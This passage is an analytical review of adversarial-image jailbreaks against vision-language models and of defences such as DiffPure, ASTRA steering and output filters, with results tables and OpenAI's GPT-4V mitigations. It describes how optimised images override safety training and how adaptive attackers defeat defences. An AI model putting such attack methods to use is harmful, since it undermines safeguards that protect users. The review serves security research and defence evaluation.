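Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked directly, so there is little doubt that optimised images can jailbreak open VLMs in general. However, they optimised their images on harmful requests paired with useful answers, whereas the Princeton study used 66 derogatory sentences and no requests. Schaeffer's results therefore don't show whether the Princeton method would also work on newer models. Two groups have published results for it on such models, each using it as a baseline for its own attack.

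In the first test, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, used the method to optimise an image on Qwen2-VL, Alibaba's open 7-billion-parameter model. They tested it on 315 harmful requests from SafeBench, and a language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. Qwen2-VL complied with 18.41% of the requests (about 58) without an attack and 0.95% (about 3) with the image, so by this measure the image made the model safer. In the second test, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, found clear increases in compliance on three other open models.

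| Run by | Model attacked | Requests | No attack | Princeton method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | SafeBench | 18.4% | 0.95% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | AdvBench | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 26.2% | 5.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | MM-SafetyBench | 5.9% | 23.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | InternVL3.5-8B | MM-SafetyBench | 5.0% | 26.2% |
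| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | MM-SafetyBench | 5.2% | 24.9% |

Qwen2-VL is vulnerable to optimised inputs. Cui and colleagues also tested two other attacks on it, and these had success rates on SafeBench of 82% using an image alone and 98% using an image with added text. The problem therefore lies in the Princeton method or in how Cui and colleagues carried it out.

Their account of the training text is ambiguous. They write that they followed the original procedure and optimised the image on the derogatory sentences for 5,000 steps, but also that, for fairness, all the methods used a small set of SafeBench requests as training text. The two statements may describe different experiments.

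Even a faithful run could have lowered the score, because the judge would have counted abusive replies that ignored the request as failures. The re-run on MiniGPT-4 had produced some replies of this kind. The compliance rates alone can't show whether Qwen2-VL also produced them or whether the optimisation failed.

Zhang and colleagues found increases of 17 to 21 percentage points, which are better evidence that the method still has some effect. Their study, published in October 2026, used recent models, ran each test five times and used OpenAI's GPT-6 as the judge. But they used separate training text for each of 13 categories of harmful request, so these figures do not show whether the effect spreads to unrelated requests. They also measured the no-attack rate using text alone, without an ordinary picture, so some of the increase could come from adding any image.

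Zhang and colleagues also tested universality by trying a single image on 40 harmful requests that were not used to optimise it. On Qwen3-VL, the Princeton method succeeded on an average of 17 of them over five runs. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the image without a no-attack success rate for the same 40 requests.

A much simpler attack, using pictures related to the request with words printed on them, produced average rates between 24.6% and 29.6% on the three models, slightly higher than the Princeton method's on each. Both groups had an interest in showing that their own attack was stronger and less reason to tune the Princeton method for a new model, so their results are weak evidence that it cannot work well on these models. But the results also don't support assuming that its large effects on MiniGPT-4 carry over.

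### Commercial models

Qi and colleagues warned that attackers might use open models to make images that attack proprietary ones, but they did not test this. Chen and colleagues tested jailbreaks in 2024 on models including OpenAI's GPT-4V. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Chen's group separately confirmed that the Princeton images transfer poorly.

Cui and colleagues took the image they had made on Qwen2-VL and tested it on three small commercial models. They used a selection of requests that left out the most harmful ones.

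| Model | No attack | Princeton method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 11.5% |

The image lowered compliance on all three models. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably given only about 50 requests, so the small drop on GPT-4.1-nano means little. More importantly, the image had also failed on the model it was made for, so it is a poor test of whether a successful Princeton image would transfer.

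The same image gave mixed results on five other open models. It raised compliance with the SafeBench requests from 46.0% to 67.6% on GLM-4.1V and from 14.3% to 28.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, but lowered it from 80.3% to 57.5% on LLaVA-1.6. The average over all five rose slightly, from 40.6% to 41.5%.

Some newer attacks reportedly transfer to other models to some extent. Cui and colleagues report an average success rate of 32.3% on small commercial models, compared with 20.0% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues report higher rates on two larger commercial models, 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they give no rates without an attack, and their method uses information about how the target models respond. These results weaken the case for treating a private model as safe from images made on other models, but they are not evidence that the 2023 images transfer.

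## Defences and the response of developers and policymakers

Adversarial images made on one model rarely jailbreak another, which gives some protection to models whose weights are secret. But many online services run openly available models, whose weights an attacker can download and use to optimise an image. Qi and colleagues therefore considered defences for operators of these services. They judged the two standard defences for image classifiers poorly suited, tested a third called DiffPure, and discussed filtering the model's output.

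### Why defences built for classifiers fit poorly

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

For each training image $x$ with correct answer $y$, the inner step of adversarial training searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget ε, that most increases the model's error $L$. The outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. Robustness certification goes further by proving that no change below a stated size can alter a classifier's answer.

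Qi and colleagues thought both methods required too much computation for models as large as modern language models. Most versions also assume a fixed list of classes, but a VLM can write any text. Both methods protect only against small changes to the image, and an attacker who is also the user doesn't need to keep the changes small.

The first two objections have weakened since 2023. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation, but they trained an image encoder this way from scratch on web-scale data. Under attack at 4/255, their encoder classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while OpenAI's standard encoder classified none correctly. On unaltered pictures, their encoder scored 74.8%, against 76.6% for the standard one. They then extended the method to open-ended text. During instruction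 tuning, they altered each image to make the model predict the wrong next token, and trained the model to predict the right one. This worked with the robust encoder but produced a useless model with an ordinary one.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built VLMs around encoders that had already had large-scale adversarial training, and they report an improvement of more than 10% against jailbreaks. But the protection fades quickly as the attacker is allowed to change each pixel more. The larger of their two models scored 110.4 on a standard measure of caption quality with unaltered images, 76.6 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and 47.1 at 8/255, half the smallest limit in the Princeton study. The robust encoder also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on questions about text in pictures was 24.3%, compared with 44.1% for the same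 kind of VLM with a standard encoder.

### DiffPure

DiffPure cleans the image before the model receives it, so it needs no retraining and works with any VLM. The operator first mixes the image with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\, \eta$$

Here $x_0$ is the submitted image, $\eta$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ sets the proportions. Qi and colleagues tried noise weights ($\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$) of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which leave the image with weights of 0.97, 0.87 and 0.66. The operator then passes the noisy picture to a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing it step by step. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.5. The adversarial pattern depends on precise pixel values, so the added noise should disrupt it, and the diffusion model should fill in what an ordinary picture would contain.

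They measured the effect on MiniGPT-4 with RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the percentage of continuations that were toxic according to Perspective. The baseline with a benign image is 34.8%.

| Adversarial image | No defence | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
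| Unconstrained | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

DiffPure brought toxicity for the unconstrained image slightly below the baseline at every noise level. It was much less effective on the image with perturbations limited to 16/255, which had raised toxicity 18.8 points above the baseline. DiffPure removed 3.8 of those points at the lowest noise level and 5.5 at the highest. Only the middle level brought all four images within three points of the baseline.

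The researchers' descriptions are more favourable than these figures. In the preprint, they write that all three noise levels "effectively purify" the images and that toxicity returns to the baseline. In the AAAI version, they say that DiffPure can neutralise the images and prevent jailbreaking. But three of the twelve results are still 13 to 15 points above the baseline, and the test measured toxic continuations, not compliance with harmful requests.

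The researchers also did not try an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and optimises the image with it in place. They acknowledge that DiffPure might fail against such an attack.

### What purification leaves behind

A later study, *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025), helps to explain the toxicity that remains. Wang, Zuo and colleagues applied DiffPure to the Princeton team's images, using a different diffusion model. They also tested the original photograph with unoptimised random noise added.

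| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 34.8% |
| Photograph with random noise | 44.1% |
| Photograph with random noise, after DiffPure | 44.3% |
| Adversarial, ε = 16/255, after DiffPure | 45.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 32/255, after DiffPure | 45.5% |
| Adversarial, ε = 64/255, after DiffPure | 44.5% |

These results are for the lightest of three DiffPure settings. All three adversarial images ended up at about the same level as the noisy photograph, regardless of attack strength. Identity attacks, the main subject of the Princeton training sentences, fell from 8.4–15.9% of continuations to 2.5–2.9%, about the same as with the ordinary photograph. DiffPure seems to remove the optimised pattern, and the remaining toxicity seems to come from giving MiniGPT-4 a degraded picture. Heavier settings reduced the overall rate for the image at 16/255 to about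 38%, but left the other two at 42% to 44%.

The noise result also affects how to interpret the original experiments, which used a clean photograph as the baseline. Random noise of roughly the same size as the adversarial changes raised toxicity by 4 to 12 points, while the attacks raised it by 19 to 32. Noise alone may therefore account for some of the measured effect, perhaps a fifth to two-fifths.

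To make VLMs more tolerant of noise, Wang, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on about 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, adding random noise to most of the images. They adjusted only the image encoder in two of the models, and also the linear layer in MiniGPT-4. The training took about three hours on one processor. They then used DiffPure to process images before they reached the fine-tuned model. The table shows toxic continuations under attacks at 32/255 and scores on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images.

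| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary image | Attack | Attack, with DiffPure | MM-Vet before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 53.7% | 11.9–13.6% | 26.7, 26.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.6% | 62.5% | 42.5–43.9% | 33.0, 30.3 |
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 70.6% | 32.8–33.4% | 59.9, 56.2 |

Fine-tuning more than halved MiniGPT-4's toxicity with an ordinary image but gave little protection against an optimised one. With DiffPure added, toxicity in all three models returned roughly to their new baselines. The models lost little ability, though the MM-Vet scores do not include the effect of DiffPure. DiffPure's diffusion model works at 256 by 256 pixels, so the operator has to shrink each picture and enlarge it again, which could lose small print or fine detail.

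In these tests, the attacker optimised the images without the diffusion step, so the results don't show how well purification would work against an adaptive attack. The same is true of a smaller test in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), in which a related method restored normal behaviour after a jailbreak attack at 16/255. The researchers left systematic testing against jailbreaks to later work.

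### Steering the model's internal state

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, propose a different defence, ASTRA, which leaves the image unchanged and alters the model's internal vectors as it generates text. They tested it against an adaptive attack, and the results show how much difference such an attack can make.

The defence starts with 16 adversarial images optimised using PGD. Random selections of the vectors that represent each image are then hidden to measure how this changes the probability that the model agrees to a harmful request. This identifies the 15 vectors that contribute most to the jailbreak. The difference between the model's internal state with and without those vectors, averaged over the images, gives a steering vector $v$ that points in the direction of the jailbreak.

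As the defended model writes each new token, ASTRA adjusts its internal state $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \cdot \max\left(\frac{(h-h_0)^\top v}{\|h-h_0\|\,\|v\|}\,\|h\|,\; 0\right)\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The vector $h_0$ is the average internal state over many ordinary inputs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the difference between the current state and that average. If the state has moved towards the jailbreak direction, ASTRA pushes it back in proportion. Otherwise, the maximum is zero and ASTRA leaves the state unchanged. A fixed correction would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

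The researchers tested ASTRA with new PGD images at the Princeton study's four perturbation budgets. A classifier judged whether the model complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Ordinary image | Attack, no defence | Attack, with ASTRA | Adaptive attack, with ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.6% | 44.6–53.6% | 9.1–15.5% | 13.6–24.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.0% | 67.3–76.4% | 5.0–18.2% | 58.2–69.1% |

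Against an attacker unaware of the defence, ASTRA brought MiniGPT-4's compliance below its rate with an ordinary image. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker who had the model's weights, the steering vector and every other setting. MiniGPT-4 remained fairly well protected against this attack, but Qwen2-VL lost most of its protection, with ASTRA lowering the success rate by only 7 to 13 points. LLaVA-1.5 fell in between, with a success rate of 30% to 35%, compared with 52% to 56% undefended.

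Wang, Wang and Zhang conclude that ASTRA still protects models in most cases. This is fair for toxic continuations, since scores on Qwen2-VL stayed below half the undefended level even under adaptive attack, but it overstates how well ASTRA stops the same model from complying with harmful requests.

ASTRA added less than 1 millisecond to the 173 milliseconds that MiniGPT-4 takes per token. JailGuard, a rival defence that generates nine responses to altered copies of the input and compares them, took 1,558 milliseconds. On the MM-Vet benchmark, ASTRA lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by two points, while the other two models' scores changed by about a point or less.

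The steering vectors also worked against some attacks they were not built for. With vectors made from adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, ASTRA cut the success rate of the Zou group's optimised text strings on MiniGPT-4 from 58.2% to 9.1%. This suggests optimised text and optimised images push the model in partly the same direction. Pictures of written requests were harder to stop on Qwen2-VL, where the success rate fell only from 38.8% to 33.8%.

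### Filtering the output, and models that attackers run themselves

An operator can also check the model's reply before the user receives it, using a classifier such as Perspective or OpenAI's moderation tool, or a second language model. Such a filter processes only the text, so an image optimised to manipulate the VLM has no direct effect on it.

Qi and colleagues point out that classifiers used to filter harmful replies are unreliable, as the disagreements between raters in their own tests showed. A filter strict enough to catch most harmful replies will also block harmless ones, which makes the model less useful and may be unfair to some groups of users.

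Attackers who run the model on their own computers can leave out DiffPure, ASTRA or the output filter. Only protection built into the weights remains, and they can try to undo that too. Qi and colleagues take this as a warning about releasing powerful models openly. Anyone with a copy of the model can also weaken its safety training by further fine-tuning, without using an optimised image.

The defences matter most for online services built on open models. The operator can add protection, but an attacker can prepare images privately on a copy of the same model. Adaptive attacks are also most realistic against these services, since an attacker who knows or guesses the defence can reproduce it.

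### OpenAI's response

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with a system card describing the model's risks and OpenAI's safety tests. In the AAAI version of their paper, Qi and colleagues write that OpenAI referred to their work in the card, had confirmed similar threats in private tests, and eventually introduced a set of mitigations as a result. They conclude that the general risks they identified extend to commercial models.

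OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) cites the June 2023 workshop paper when discussing a different kind of attack, in which users place in an image "some of the logical reasoning needed to break the model". OpenAI's examples are screenshots of written instructions and visual cues that a person could also follow. To test for such attacks, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots.

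As a mitigation, OpenAI ran images through text-recognition software and applied its moderation scores to any words it found. It also trained the model to refuse requests that are harmful only when text and image are combined. To make training examples, it had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases in a written request, replaced them with pictures, and had people check the results. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. With an additional refusal system, it refused every request in a set of screenshots.

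Text recognition would find nothing in a Princeton image, because its pattern contains no words. Refusal training might help somewhat, but even after safety fine-tuning, an optimised image raised MiniGPT-4's toxicity from 16.0% to 53.7%. OpenAI reports no test of gradient-optimised images in the card. The section on "visual vulnerabilities" covers other weaknesses, such as the model favouring whichever of several images comes first.

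The card shows that OpenAI knew of the Princeton work, treated jailbreaks through images as a real threat, and took steps against readable instructions in pictures. It does not show that the paper prompted those steps, or that optimised images worked on GPT-4V. Qi and colleagues may have had other information, but they cite only the card. It supports their conclusion if "multi-modal attacks" means any jailbreak that uses an image, but not if the term means the optimised-image attack they invented.

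In the press, The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* blurred the same distinction by describing the Princeton attack and OpenAI's screenshots as if they were one threat. It presented OpenAI as having been forced to run its tests after researchers jailbroke language models with images. It also stressed that the attack needed only a single high-end processor and that the researchers had published their code.

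### How researchers later saw the problem

Ashwinee Panda, one of the Princeton paper's authors, later put more of the blame on safety training than on vision. In *When Images Fool AI Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Panda says that features from the image encoder somehow override the language model's alignment, and that developers spend heavily on a model's initial training but very little on alignment. Follow-up work by the team suggested that alignment takes shortcuts, leaving a shallow layer of caution over a model that would otherwise produce harmful text. Shallow alignment fits the finding that optimised text can jailbreak Vicuna without any image, but it doesn't explain why an image produced from sentences about three groups also works for requests about crime.

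Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University, who was not involved in the Princeton study, told the magazine that research on defences had seen no major breakthrough in five years. Robey considers adversarial training harder for generative models than for classifiers, partly because it needs hardware that few outside industry have. Robey recommends combining several imperfect defences, in the hope that each covers gaps in the others. Purification, steering and output filters could be combined, since they act at different stages. An adaptive attacker would then have to defeat all of them at once, which may still be possible, given the results for ASTRA on Qwen2-VL.

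Robey is more worried about products built on these models, such as robots and self-driving cars, because a developer's tests of a chatbot may not cover how another company uses it. In Florida International University's *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), researchers report that their newer image attack nearly doubled the number of harmful responses from BLIP-2, an older open model. They urge companies, including small businesses, to restrict access to their AI systems and check a model's safeguards before using it.

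### The policy argument

Qi and colleagues also address lawmakers in the preprint, though not in the AAAI version. Some participants in policy debates had proposed making RLHF a standard safety requirement. They quote Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who called RLHF the best available method for improving datasets and tackling bias and copyright infringement. Zenner suggested that the EU's AI Act could promote and standardise such methods.

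Qi and colleagues argue that safety training on text does not automatically protect a model's other inputs. They say each new type of input, such as images or audio, needs its own investment in defence, and that rules should leave room for best practice to change. As evidence, they report that adversarial images made a LLaVA model based on LLaMA-2-Chat far more toxic despite its RLHF.

That result supports the argument against treating RLHF as sufficient, but it does not show that RLHF is useless, since the same model was by far the least toxic of the three when given an ordinary image. Zenner was also writing mainly about data quality, bias and copyright, so the preprint responds to a broader claim than the one it quotes. The point about regulation does not depend on Zenner, however, because a developer can comply with a law that requires a particular training method and still release a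 model that an adversarial image can jailbreak. Requiring developers to test every type of input a model accepts, including against attackers who know its defences, would address this weakness more directly.
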